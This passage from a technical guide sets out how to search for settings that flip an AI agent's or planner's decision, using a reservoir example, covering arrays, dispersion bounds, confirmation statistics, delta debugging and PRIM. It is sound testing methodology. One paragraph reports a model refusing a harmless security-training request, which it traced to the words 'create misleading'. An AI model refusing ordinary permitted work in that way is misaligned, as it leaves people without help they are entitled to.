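The average error for groups of combinations was below 7%, and the method required 60% to 80% fewer runs. The largest error was about 11 percentage points, in a group where all three changes were fairly strong. Training on single and paired tests gave better predictions than training on the same number of random combinations. Predictions were less accurate for tasks where strong changes combined unpredictably, and Arif and colleagues recommend running some three-way tests when testers suspect this.

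For the reservoir, testing every change to one or two factors at the ends of their ranges would take 1 + 20 + 180 = 201 runs, including the run with no changes. One of the pairs would reveal the flip under Rule B. Under Rule A, all 201 runs would return "hold", because two changes lower the margin only to 0.5. A model trained on those decisions would see no examples of a release, so it would have to be trained on the margins instead.

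TestifAI also predicts accuracy averaged over many inputs, whereas a search for flips concerns individual decisions. Wan and Wang found joint failures in about half a percent of the Qwen models' tests, a rate much smaller than TestifAI's typical error. A tester could use these predictions to decide which combinations to run next, but would still have to run them to find the flips.

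## How coverage and cost grow with the number of uncertain factors

The reservoir has ten uncertain factors, but an agent that reads long instructions and many documents could easily have 40. Some searches barely notice the difference, while others become impossible. The table shows how many runs each one takes with k factors:

| Search | Formula | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
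| One-at-a-time, both ends | 2k + 1 | 11 | 21 | 41 | 81 |
| Ten repeated chains | 10(k + 1) | 60 | 110 | 210 | 410 |
| Total Sobol' indices, 1,024 starts | 1,024(k + 1) | 6,144 | 11,264 | 21,504 | 41,984 |
| Pairwise covering array, two values | grows with log k | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Full factorial, two values | 2^k | 32 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 trillion |
| Grid with spacing 0.5 (five values) | 5^k | 3,125 | 9.8 million | 95 trillion | 9 × 10²⁷ |

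The number of runs grows linearly in the top three rows, so going from 20 factors to 40 roughly doubles it. The pairwise array grows logarithmically, so the same doubling of factors adds one run. In the last two rows, growth is exponential, and doubling the factors squares the number of runs. At one cent per run, a full factorial costs about $10,500 with 20 factors and $11 billion with 40. The count rises further if the order of the changes matters. Arif and colleagues calculate that accounting for order would increase their 216 combinations of three changes to 916.

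The searches that need fewer runs also reveal less. One-at-a-time testing measures each factor's effect only from the nominal case, while repeated chains and total Sobol' indices measure it across the space of factor values. A pairwise array covers only pairs of end values rather than every combination, as a full factorial does.

Only the grid puts a run near every setting, but the largest distance from a setting to its nearest run grows as factors are added. With k factors, a setting can be 0.25 away from the nearest grid value in every factor at once, which puts it 0.25 × √k from the nearest run, or 0.56 with five factors and 1.58 with 40.

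### Why a random search can avoid the exponential cost

The *fill distance* is the largest distance from any setting to its nearest run. *Covering of high-dimensional sets* (Zhigljavsky and Noonan, 2022) lists other names for it, including covering radius and dispersion, but dispersion has a different meaning below.

The number of runs needed to keep the fill distance small grows exponentially with the number of factors. For every setting to be within 0.5 of a run, balls of radius 0.5 centred on the runs must cover the box. Dividing the volume of the box by the volume of one ball gives a minimum of 195 runs with five factors, about 411,000 with ten and 43 trillion with 20.

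Under Rule B, 47 random runs give a 95% chance of finding the flip whether the system has 10 factors or 40, because that chance depends only on the share of the space where the decision flips.

These two facts are consistent because they concern regions of different shapes. A ball restricts every factor, so its share of the box shrinks with each factor added. A ball of radius 0.5 fills 20% of the box with two factors, 0.5% with five and 0.00024% with ten. Rule B's flip region restricts only factors 1 and 2 and spans the full range of all the others, so adding 30 factors that don't affect the decision leaves its share at 1/16.

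The cost of a random search therefore depends on how many factors must move together. Suppose the decision flips only if each of t factors is in a given quarter of its range:

| Factors that must move together (t) | Share of the space | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 11 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 47 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 191 |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 3,067 |
| 10 | 1/1,048,576 | 3.1 million |

These numbers are the same for any k. Each extra factor that has to move multiplies the number of runs needed by about four. A wider target needs fewer runs. If each of five factors had to be in a given half of its range instead of a given quarter, 95 runs would be enough.

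In an additive system, a flip doesn't require any one factor to take a particular value, and extra factors can make flips easier to find. Suppose the reservoir follows Rule A but gains new factors, each able to move the margin by up to 0.2 in either direction. If the nominal margin stays at 0.9, the flip region grows from 0.6% of the space with ten factors to about 4% with 20 and 11% with 40. The runs needed for a 95% chance of finding a flip fall from 492 to about 73 and then 26, because there are more ways for small changes to add up to a flip.

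Getting close to one particular setting is much harder. *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (Noonan and Zhigljavsky, 2022) studied a search for an unknown point among 20 factors, each with a range of length 1. It took about 10,800 random runs to have a 90% chance of landing within a distance of 1 of the point. The standard formula gives 89 because it assumes that the whole region within that distance lies inside the factors' ranges, but with 20 factors most of it lies outside. Replacing the random points with a Sobol' sequence, a popular low-discrepancy sequence, helped slightly with ten factors but made almost no difference with more.

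Noonan and Zhigljavsky got closer to the target by sampling only the middle of the box. Using the middle 80% of each range cut the number of runs from 10,800 to 6,300. This works badly for a tester looking for flips, because flips often lie towards the ends of the ranges. In the reservoir example, sampling this way would cut the share of settings that flip from 0.61% to 0.07% under Rule A, and from 6.3% to 3.5% under Rule B.

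A design can also be close to nearly every setting but far from the ones that matter. Zhigljavsky and Noonan describe 512 runs in a ten-factor box the same size as the reservoir's, with every factor at 0.5 or −0.5. These runs come within 1.35 of 99.9% of settings, but the fill distance is 2.12. The most distant settings are corners of the box, where flips are unusually common under Rule A.

### Hitting every box of a given size

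The 47 runs have a 95% chance of finding one particular region that fills 1/16 of the space, but they will probably miss some other region of the same size. A tester who wants a guarantee can work out how many runs it takes to hit every such region.

Mathematicians have studied this question for boxes with sides parallel to the axes, which include Rule B's flip region. The *dispersion* of a set of points is the volume of the largest box that contains none of them, as a share of the whole space. The fewest points that can keep the dispersion below a given level depends surprisingly little on the number of factors:

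- **Boxes larger than half of the space.** One run at the centre hits them all. A box that misses the centre must lie entirely to one side of it in at least one factor, so it can't fill more than half of the space.
- **Boxes between a quarter and a half.** The number of runs has a limit that doesn't depend on k. Sosnovec (2017), in *A note on minimal dispersion of point sets in the unit cube*, proved this by placing the runs along the diagonal, where every factor has the same value. From a tighter limit given by Arman and Litvak (2024), in *Minimal dispersion on the cube and the torus*, 11 runs can hit every box that fills more than 30% of the space, even with a million factors.
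- **Boxes of a fixed size, a quarter or smaller.** The number of runs grows with the logarithm of k.

Dividing each factor's range in half shows where the logarithm comes from. Each run puts every factor in either its upper or its lower half. If two factors are in matching halves in every run, no run combines the upper half of one with the lower half of the other, which leaves an empty box filling a quarter of the space. To avoid this, every factor needs its own pattern of upper and lower halves across the runs. With n runs there are 2ⁿ patterns, so 40 factors need at least six runs and 1,000 need at least ten. The number of runs in a pairwise covering array grows slowly for the same reason.

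Sosnovec also proved that a number of runs proportional to log k is enough. A box of fixed volume can be narrow in only a few factors. For example, a box that fills 1/16 of the space can restrict at most four factors to half their range or less, because (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. So the number of substantially different boxes grows only as a power of k. Each extra run cuts the chance of missing any given box by a constant proportion, so the number of runs only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of boxes.

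Trödler, Volec and Vybíral (2023) showed in *A tight lower bound on the minimal dispersion* that halving the volume of the boxes nearly quadruples the number of runs, as long as the boxes are fairly large for the number of factors, k. For small boxes, the number of runs no longer grows logarithmically with k. In *Lower bounds on the minimal dispersion of point sets via cover-free families* (2025), the same three mathematicians proved that once each box fills less than 1/√k of the space, the number of runs must grow at least in proportion to √k. For even smaller boxes, it grows almost in proportion to k.

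*Expected dispersion of uniformly distributed points* (Hinrichs, Krieg and colleagues, 2019) proved that the number of random runs needed grows in proportion to k, not logarithmically. The proof constructs a large box that contains none of the runs. For each run, it takes the factor with the highest value and ends the box just below that value along that factor. With many factors, the highest value in a run is usually close to the top of its range, so each cut removes very little. After ten random runs with ten factors, the largest empty box fills at least 37% of the space on average.

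Guaranteeing a hit in every box therefore takes many more runs than getting a good chance of hitting a particular one. According to an explicit bound quoted by Hinrichs and colleagues, about 8,000 runs are enough to hit every box that fills 1/16 of a ten-factor space, while 47 runs give a 95% chance of hitting a particular box of that size. The true minimum for hitting every box may be far below 8,000.

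The guarantee also applies only to flip regions that contain a large box. Under Rule A, the flip region fills 0.61% of the space, but the largest box inside it fills only 0.00025%, so a set of runs could hit every box that fills 1/16 of the space and still miss the flip.

### Effective dimension

A system with 40 factors may behave as if it had far fewer. The *effective dimension* measures this. Calculating it involves splitting the variance of the margin into parts that come from single factors, pairs, triples and so on. The effective dimension is either the number of factors needed to account for nearly all of the variance (usually 99%) or the highest order of interaction needed to do so.

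Rule B has an effective dimension of two in both senses. Rule A's effective dimension is ten in terms of factors but one in terms of interactions, because the effects add. The tester can't tell from either of Rule A's numbers that a flip takes at least five factors when the rest stay at their nominal values. A low effective dimension makes the margin easier to predict, but the tester still has to work out which changes would bring it to zero.

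Yu and Joseph say that effect sparsity, where only a small subset of the factors has much influence, is common in almost all systems. They design experiments for computer models of physical systems, so their claim is weaker evidence about an agent that reads 40 instructions. A random search benefits from sparsity automatically, but other searches benefit only if the tester can identify the few factors that matter.

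### Testing factors in groups

In *sequential bifurcation*, the tester changes a whole group of factors at once to look for the important ones. If the change has no effect, the tester drops the group. Otherwise, the tester splits the group in two and tests each half.

Take an invented system with 16 factors and a margin of 0.9 when all of them are low. Setting factor 3 or factor 12 high lowers the margin by 0.4, and the other 14 have no effect. The search could go like this:

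| Factors set high | Margin | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | |
| 1 to 16 | 0.1 | At least one factor matters |
| 1 to 8 | 0.5 | Both halves contain a factor that matters |
| 1 to 4 | 0.5 | Factors 5 to 8 have no effect |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 | Factors 1 and 2 have no effect |
| 1 to 3 | 0.5 | Factor 3 matters and factor 4 does not |
| 1 to 12 | 0.1 | Factors 13 to 16 have no effect |
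| 1 to 10 | 0.5 | Factors 9 and 10 have no effect |
| 1 to 11 | 0.5 | Factor 12 matters and factor 11 does not |

The search takes nine runs, compared with 17 for changing each factor separately. The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. If two out of 1,024 factors mattered, one in each half of the list, the search would take 21 runs instead of 1,025. According to *Design of Experiments for Screening*, groups of unequal size can save more runs when the tester already has some idea of the effect sizes.

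The method assumes that effects within a group don't cancel. The tester therefore has to know which end of each range lowers the margin and call that end "high". If factor 12 raised the margin by 0.4 instead of lowering it, the margin would be 0.9 in both of the first two runs. The tester would stop there and wrongly conclude that none of the 16 factors mattered.

This happens in the reservoir under Rule B. The system holds the water when all ten factors are at −1 and when all ten are at 1, with a margin of 0.9 in each case. The search ends after these two runs, so it never tests a high factor 1 with a low factor 2.

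*Design of Experiments for Screening* describes checking for interactions by pairing each run with its mirror image, in which every high factor becomes low and every low factor high. If the mirror-image runs identify different factors from the original runs, there are probably interactions. The check doesn't help under Rule B, because the first two runs are already mirror images of each other.

Under Rule A, the second run flips the decision, with a margin of −1.1. Setting every factor to the end that should favour release is therefore worth doing early in any search, since it takes only one run. Measuring all ten effects would take 11 runs in total, the same as a single chain, because every group contains at least one important factor.

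With a language-model agent, the tester would have to estimate each margin from repeated answers, and one wrong estimate could discard half of the factors. Some versions of the method control how often this happens, but they require more runs.

### Calculating the flips caused by goals

For an explicit planner with linear goals, the tester doesn't have to search the weights. With the facts fixed, each plan's total value changes along a straight line as weight moves from one goal to another. The decision flips where another plan's line crosses above the current plan's.

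If the planner has a short list of options, the tester can calculate every crossing directly. But many planners choose from an enormous number of plans and return only the best one for a given set of weights. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) defines a *convex coverage set* as a set of plans that includes a best one for every choice of linear weights. The *optimistic linear support* algorithm builds this set by calculating which weights to try next.

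Suppose a reservoir planner has two goals, flood protection with weight w and irrigation with weight 1 − w. It has three possible plans, which the tester doesn't know in advance:

| Plan | Flood protection | Irrigation | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9w |
| Release some | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.1w |
| Release a lot | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.6w |

1. **Solve at the extremes.** At w = 0 the planner returns "hold", and at w = 1 it returns "release a lot". Both have a value of 0.9.
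2. **Find where the known lines cross.** These two cross at w = 0.4, where both plans are worth 0.54. This is called a corner weight.
3. **Solve at the corner weight.** The planner returns a new plan, "release some", worth 0.64.
4. **Find the new corners.** "Release some" crosses "hold" at w = 0.3 and "release a lot" at w = 0.6. The old corner at 0.4 is now obsolete.
5. **Rank the corners by how much a new plan could improve on them.** The best achievable value is a convex function of w, so between two solved weights it can't rise above the straight line joining their values. That leaves room for an improvement of at most 0.075 at w = 0.3 and 0.067 at w = 0.6, so the tester tries 0.3 first.
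6. **Stop when no corner produces a better plan.** Neither one does, so the set is complete.

After five planner runs, the tester knows the best plan for every weight: "hold" below 0.3, "release some" from 0.3 to 0.6, and "release a lot" above 0.6. If the nominal weight on flood protection is 0.2, the decision flips to "release some" at 0.3. Testing only w = 1 would have revealed the flip to "release a lot" but not the one to "release some".

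*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies the same steps to an electricity network, using a learning algorithm instead of the exact planner. If the number of possible plans is finite, so is the number of corner weights. The search must therefore end with the complete set, as *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) explains for a related method.

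The tester can also stop early and use the remaining possible improvement as a bound on the error. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015), in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-Objective Coordination*, found that a method of this kind could compute an approximate set in a fraction of the time, and that it was faster than their alternative for small and medium numbers of goals. With more goals, the corners become the vertices of a many-sided shape, which can have a great many of them.

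The thresholds are exact only if the planner finds the best plan at each weight and combines the goals linearly. A learned policy may be slightly worse than the best one, which shifts the thresholds. They are also not guaranteed to be exact for fallback routines or language-model agents, which are exceptions to the guarantees for single changes too.

### Pairs that join a goal to a fact

The calculation is valid only for one set of facts. Suppose new information raises the irrigation score of "release some" from 0.6 to 0.65. With the weight on flood protection at 0.2, the planner still holds the water, but the flip threshold for that weight has fallen from 0.30 to about 0.26. Raising the weight to 0.28 now flips the decision, which it would not have done before.

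Testing goals and facts separately takes far fewer runs than testing them together. For the reservoir, testing all combinations of end values takes 2⁴ = 16 runs for the four goals and 2⁶ = 64 for the six facts, or 80 in total, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for all ten factors together.

However, those 80 runs never change a goal and a fact at the same time. Ten factors form 45 pairs:

| Type of pair | Number | Tested by the 80 runs? |
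|---|---|---|
| Two goals | 6 | Yes |
| Two facts | 15 | Yes |
| A goal and a fact | 4 × 6 = 24 | No |

Testing goals and facts separately leaves out 53% of the pairs, and these are the pairs most likely to interact in a system that multiplies weights by outcomes. It also leaves out 80% of the triples, because 96 of the 120 possible triples include at least one goal and at least one fact.

Rule B happens to involve two goals, so the 16 goal runs would find it. If the rule instead combined a heavy weight on flood protection with a high chance of a storm, all 80 runs would return "hold", but the six-run pairwise array over all ten factors would find the flip.

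With an explicit planner, the tester can combine the two approaches. A pairwise array for the six facts takes six settings, and at each one the tester can calculate the exact weights at which the best plan changes. This covers every possible set of weights alongside every combination of extreme values for any two facts. In the example with two goals and three plans, this would take about 30 planner runs. Nobody can calculate a language-model agent's thresholds this way, so with such an agent the tester should vary goals and facts in the same runs from the start.

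## Dividing a budget, confirming flips and reporting the result

Each kind of search misses something that another would catch, so a tester with a fixed budget should divide it among several. With a language-model agent, a good order is:

1. Rerun the nominal case to measure the noise floor.
2. Change one factor at a time.
3. Test combinations with a pairwise array.
4. Spread runs over the whole space.
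5. Follow the most promising results with adaptive chains.
6. Confirm the flips and shrink them.

The noise floor comes first because it determines how many times the tester has to repeat everything else. Single changes come next because their results are the easiest to interpret, and because it's better to know whether one factor can flip the decision by itself before reading the array's results. Adaptive chains come late so that they can start from the best leads. Confirmation comes last because only flips the tester means to report are worth many reruns.

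The tester should draw the random settings for step 4 before the search starts and not change them afterwards. Adjusting them in response to earlier results would invalidate the limit the settings put on the size of the flip region.

### A 600-run plan for 12 factors

Suppose a language-model agent now runs the reservoir. The tester adds two factors to the original ten, the legal minimum flow downstream and the market price of power, and can afford 600 runs:

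| Stage | Runs | How the tester spends them |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal case | 30 | 20 at the start and 10 alongside the confirmation runs |
| Single changes | 72 | Both ends of 12 ranges, three runs each |
| Pairwise array | 45 | 15 settings, three runs each |
| Random settings | 300 | 300 settings, one run each |
| Adaptive chains | 100 | 20 settings, five runs each |
| Confirmation | 53 | Three candidate flips, ten runs each, then 23 runs to shrink one of them |

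The array uses three values per factor (low, nominal and high), and 15 settings can cover every pair of values for any two of the 12 factors. Half of the budget goes to random settings because no other stage bounds the size of the flip region. A tester who cares only about finding a flip could use a space-filling design for that half instead.

The results of each stage can change the plan for the next. If the first 20 nominal runs all agree, three runs per single change are reasonable. If the system releases the water in four of them, the decision is already close, and testing 14 single changes five times each would be better. Variation in the nominal case is also a weak sign that edits will flip the decision. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.23 to 0.49 between this variation and flips across four models. It measured the variation in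 one set of runs and the flips against another, so that the same random answers could not inflate both.

If a single change flips the decision in at least two of its three runs, it becomes a candidate for confirmation. The tester should then keep the changed factor at its nominal value in the array. Otherwise, that factor would flip the decision in about a third of the array's settings and hide flips with other causes.

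If a setting in the array flips the decision, any of its 66 pairs of values could be the cause. The tester can set aside the pairs that also appear in settings where the agent held the water, although the flip may depend on more than two factors. The random settings stay as they are.

The number of flips among the random settings determines how to use the adaptive runs. If the agent followed Rule B, there would be about 19 flips, enough to map the boundary of the flip region. Under Rule A there would be about two, with a 16% chance of none. If there are only one or two flips, the adaptive runs should look for smaller versions of them.

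If no earlier setting flipped the decision, the first adaptive setting should move every factor to the extreme that should favour release. Under Rule A this flips the decision immediately, and the tester can then restore factors to their original values in groups to find a smaller change. If the agent still holds the water, the chains can start from earlier settings where one answer in three was "release".

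### When to skip a stage

If a planner always gives the same answer for the same setting, each setting needs only one run. If the planner also shows its margin, testing single changes and then a greedy chain may find a flip in a few dozen runs. The random settings are then mainly for catching rules like Rule B.

Three factors with three values each give only 27 settings, so the tester can run them all and skip every stage except the noise measurement and the confirmation.

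When the budget allows very few runs, the tester may have to give up on finding a useful upper limit for the size of the flip region. Twenty random runs without a flip would still allow a flip region of 14%. With 30 runs in total, it would be better to run the nominal case five times, a two-valued pairwise array once (seven runs for 12 factors) and the setting with every factor pushed towards release once. That leaves 17 runs to check any apparent flips.

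If all the runs have to start at once, adaptive chains are impossible. Moving their 100 runs to random settings lowers the limit from 1% to 0.75%. But the tester also can't choose to rerun the settings that flipped, so even a small second batch is worth keeping to confirm them.

### Confirming a flip

The run that revealed a flip should not count towards its confirmation, because the tester chose that setting for having flipped. The plan gives each candidate ten new runs and compares them with the ten nominal runs held back for this stage. Running both sets at the same time matters with a commercial model, because its provider may have updated it since the search began. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) collected a new baseline for this reason when it compared three reruns per item with six. Its overall results were stable, but they were averages over many items, and a claim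 about a single flip needs more reruns.

Suppose the agent releases the water in six of the ten candidate runs and in none of the ten nominal runs. If both settings had the same release rate, a difference at least this large in the candidate's favour would occur only 0.5% of the time. With three candidates, a common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by three, giving 1.7%, so this flip passes. If the agent releases the water in only four of the ten candidate runs, the edit may have had an effect, but the agent still usually holds the water. That setting has a low margin and would be a good starting point for another chain.

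The ten nominal runs can also include irrelevant edits of the same length as the real one, to check whether unrelated changes in wording would also flip the decision. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compared each meaningful edit with 20 random word substitutions in the same part of the text. It corrected for the 330 statistical tests it ran.

The search may produce more than three candidates, because at a noise floor of 2%, the 300 random runs alone would produce about six false flips. The tester can first rerun each candidate twice and drop those that flip in neither rerun. This removes 96% of the false flips, but also 16% of the real flips that appear in only 60% of runs.

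When reporting a confirmed effect, the tester should give both its size and the noise level. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes a shift of 15.0 percentage points as 14 times its noise floor of 1.1 points. Reporting only the multiple could make a tiny effect look large if the noise were even smaller.

### Shrinking a flip to its causes

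To find the cause of a flip at a random setting, the tester can restore one factor at a time to its nominal value, as with a flip in a pairwise array. This time, a factor stays restored if the decision still differs from the nominal one. Otherwise, the tester returns it to its random value. One pass takes 12 runs, and the tester uses the remaining 11 confirmation runs to check the result.

Under Rule B, the pass leaves only factors 1 and 2 changed. If there are runs left, the tester can then move each factor towards its nominal value by bisection to find the smallest change that still flips the decision.

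Under Rule A, a pass that starts with the original ten factors at 1 leaves five of them changed. As in greedy search, the order determines which five. A second pass in a different order can therefore show whether a flip needs particular factors or only enough of them.

With only one run per step, chance can mislead the tester in two ways. The agent may happen to hold the water after the tester restores an irrelevant factor, which leaves that factor in the explanation unnecessarily. It may also happen to release the water after the tester restores a necessary factor, which removes part of the cause from the explanation. The 11 final runs should expose the second error.

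Software engineers call this kind of reduction *delta debugging*. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) credits the standard algorithm to Zeller and Hildebrandt. The algorithm removes large blocks first, then smaller ones, until removing any single element would make the failure disappear. A different set of causes might still be smaller. Removing blocks saves little with 12 factors, but it helps when an edit replaces a long document. *DDOR* (2026) used the method to find out why a model refused harmless requests. In one case, it reduced a question about writing a misleading email for a security training exercise to the words "create misleading".

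In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), Valle, Ali and Arrieta adapted delta debugging to systems that behave differently from run to run, and tested it on a simulated lift controller and a simulated mobile robot. Their basic version runs every shortened test 30 times. A faster version usually runs it once, and repeats it 30 times only if the failure seems to have disappeared or the search is about to finish.

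The shortened tests reproduced the failures more reliably than the originals. Valle and colleagues suggest that a long run accumulates random variation unrelated to the failure. The same could be true of long agent tasks, but the researchers shortened their tests by starting the simulation later rather than by restoring factors.

Asking the agent what change would flip its decision would take less compute than searching for one. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found such self-explanations unreliable, so the agent's answers are useful only as suggestions for what to test.

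### Counting distinct flips

Nineteen flips under Rule B have one cause, so reporting them as 19 problems would mislead readers. After shrinking the flips, the tester can group those in which the same factors moved in the same direction. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* offers developers another definition, under which a failure is new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have dealt with it.

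One search can find more flips than another but fewer kinds of flip. In a drug-discovery test in *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026), one method found more active molecules, but another found molecules from more chemical families. A search can also aim for variety from the start. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) groups promising scenarios into as many clusters as the next batch has runs, then tests the scenario nearest the centre of each cluster.

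### Describing the flip region with PRIM

A short rule, such as "the agent releases the water when both of these weights are high", is easier to use than a list of flips. Policy analysts call the search for such rules *scenario discovery*. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) describes how it fits into planning. Analysts test a policy in many possible futures, identify the conditions in which it fails, and revise the policy.

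The usual algorithm is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method, which looks for a box containing mostly flips:

1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. For each factor, consider removing the 5% of runs with the lowest values or the 5% with the highest.
3. Make whichever cut leaves the largest share of flips in the box.
4. Repeat until only a few runs are left, for example 20.
5. Choose one of the boxes along the way.

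Two measures help in choosing a box. *Density* is the share of runs in the box that are flips, and *coverage* is the share of all flips that the box contains. Smaller boxes usually have higher density and lower coverage. A box that restricts fewer factors is easier to understand.

Under Rule B, the ideal box restricts factors 1 and 2 to a quarter of their ranges each, which takes about 54 cuts. With 300 runs, PRIM will probably make a wrong cut before it gets there. Each strip it could remove first contains 15 runs, and a strip at the end of an irrelevant factor's range has a 38% chance of containing no flips. The ten irrelevant factors have 20 such strips, so about eight of them look as good to remove as the right ones.

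Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, proposed a remedy now known as REDS. It trains a random forest on the real runs, uses the forest to predict the outcome at 100,000 new random settings, and runs PRIM on those predictions instead of the original results. In one of their examples, much like Rule B, only two of five inputs mattered. With 100 runs, PRIM alone cut the ranges of irrelevant inputs, while REDS found a better box.

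Tests of REDS covered 32 mathematical functions and a simulation of an electricity grid. With 400 runs, the final boxes had an average density of 91%, compared with 81% for PRIM alone. On functions with irrelevant inputs, the boxes wrongly restricted an average of 0.1 irrelevant inputs, compared with 2.8 for PRIM alone.

The reported 75% reduction in runs comes from REDS doing about as well with 400 runs as ordinary methods did with 1,600. This compares averages at a few sample sizes, so the reduction on any one problem could be quite different. REDS also did better than PRIM when the researchers reversed some outcomes at random, except when they reversed half, which left nothing to learn.

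The forest can learn only from flips in the real runs. Under Rule A, 300 runs would include about two flips, which is too few for it to find a pattern. A box is also the wrong shape for Rule A's flip region, which depends on the sum of the factors and is better described by the condition "the changes add up to more than 4.5".

More recently, *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) used PRIM's boxes to guide the search for conditions under which planting more greenery in Copenhagen would fail to reduce stress. After each round of PRIM, the method chooses a new run inside the current box or on its edge, with help from a statistical model of the simulator.

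They also cite a rule of thumb that, for an initial sample of n runs with k factors, n^(1/k) should be at least 1.5 to 3. For 300 runs and 12 factors it is 1.6, just above the minimum. Reaching 3 would take 531,441 runs.

### Placing new runs near the boundary

A *surrogate* is a cheap statistical model that predicts the result of a run. If it also estimates its own error, the tester can use it to find settings where the decision is hardest to predict. For example:

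| Setting | Predicted margin | Typical error | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to earlier runs that held the water | 0.5 | 0.1 | Almost none |
| Close to the predicted boundary | 0.1 | 0.2 | 31% |
| Far from every earlier run | 0.6 | 0.6 | 16% |

The next run goes to the second setting, where the chance is closest to 50%. After each run, the tester updates the surrogate and chooses again.

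In *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Booth and Renganathan (2024) gave this approach a budget of 150 runs on a function with two inputs, and its estimate of the failure probability stopped improving after about 100. They therefore check the estimate every ten runs and stop using the approach when two updates in a row are smaller than the sampling error. They use the remaining runs for the random settings where the surrogate's predictions are least certain.

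Dividing the budget this way gave better estimates than using all of it on the boundary. The hardest test had six inputs, 600 runs and a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000. Plain random sampling would need about 100,000 runs to find one failure.

Booth and Renganathan's method needs a numerical output that doesn't vary between identical runs, so it suits a planner with a visible margin. A sudden jump in the margin is also a problem, because many surrogates smooth it out. Under Rule B, for example, the margin stays at 0.9 right up to the boundary.

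*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) handles jumps by predicting only which side of the boundary a setting is on. New runs chosen solely for being close to the predicted boundary clustered together and missed whole stretches of it. Spreading the runs along the boundary worked better, but on the paper's most winding boundary, random sampling did best in the early stages.

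They also left systems with random variation for later work. When testing a language-model agent, the tester can use a surrogate to help choose the 100 adaptive runs, but still has to confirm any flip found that way.

### What a clean search supports

Suppose all 600 runs return "hold". Each stage supports a different claim:

| Stage | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|
| Single changes | None of the 24 changes flipped the decision when made alone from the nominal case |
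| Pairwise array | Probably no pair of the tested values flips the decision regardless of the other factors |
| Random settings | At 95% confidence, a run at a random setting has less than a 1% chance of a different decision |
| Adaptive chains | These chains, from these starting points, found no flip |

A setting can belong to the flip region even if the agent changes its decision in only about half of the runs there, so the limit on the region itself could be as high as 2%.

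Combining the stages would be a mistake because the formula assumes independent draws from the space. Applying it to all 537 runs before confirmation gives a limit of 0.56%, but nearly half of those runs were not independent draws. Testing the same single change three times, for example, gives no information about distant settings.

Flips that fail confirmation also affect the claim. If six of the 300 random runs return "release" but none of those six settings does so consistently, the tester should still report all six. The upper limit on the chance of a different decision is then just under 4%.

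These figures describe the distribution the tester sampled. If storms are much rarer in real use than in the random settings, the tester has to reweight the results by likelihood, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends.

An adaptive search that finds no flips can still be evidence of safety if the tester knows how well the search finds them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an example of a search that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If that search finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it succeeded equally often against both, finding nothing would leave the odds unchanged. A tester can estimate how often the search succeeds against unsafe systems by planting flips in copies of the agent and running the same search on them, although real flips may be harder to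 find than planted ones.

### Why the claims stop at the tested ranges

An agent that behaved sensibly throughout the tested ranges may behave differently just outside them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an agent's behaviour in tests only partly determines what it will do elsewhere. This is true even if the agent has an internal model of causes and effects, correctly predicts the results of its decisions in the tested environment, and always chooses the option it expects to be best.

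In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. During testing, treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%, so the AI prefers A. Later it has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models fit everything in the tests equally well, including how often each result occurs with each level of blood pressure, but they predict different success rates for the new patients:

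| Internal model | Treatment A | Treatment B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | A |
| Second | 40% | 80% | B |

An observer who has seen only the tests can't tell which model the AI has, and so can't predict its choice.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In the simplest case, with two treatments and no other information about the patient, the observer can do so only if the new condition was already common in the tests. If the choice of treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, more than half of the tested patients must have had that level. In the example, only 40% did. An observer who knows only that the environment has changed, but not how, can't rule out any decision.

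Observing the agent in more environments narrows the possible explanations of how it decides. Testers don't have to predict decisions in settings they test directly, so it helps to choose wide ranges and vary goals and facts together. It also helps to know how the agent works. If a planner uses a weighted sum, a tester can calculate its decisions outside the tested range. Nobody has such a formula for a language-model agent, so if a search finds no flips at reservoir levels from 78% to 82%, that isn't evidence about what the agent would decide at 95%.

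### A checklist for judging another team's search

- Where did each range come from, and which combinations did the team exclude?
- How often did the decision change when the team reran the nominal case, and did it do so again near the end of the search?
- Did the team decide which flips would be faults before seeing any?
- How many runs went to each kind of search, and did any of them change a goal and a fact together?
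- If the report limits the size of the flip region, does that figure come only from independent random settings? What distribution did the team draw them from?
- Does the report include the flips that failed confirmation?
- Did the team confirm each flip with new runs at both settings, and compare it with an irrelevant edit?
- Which factors does each flip need, and how many distinct flips remain after grouping?
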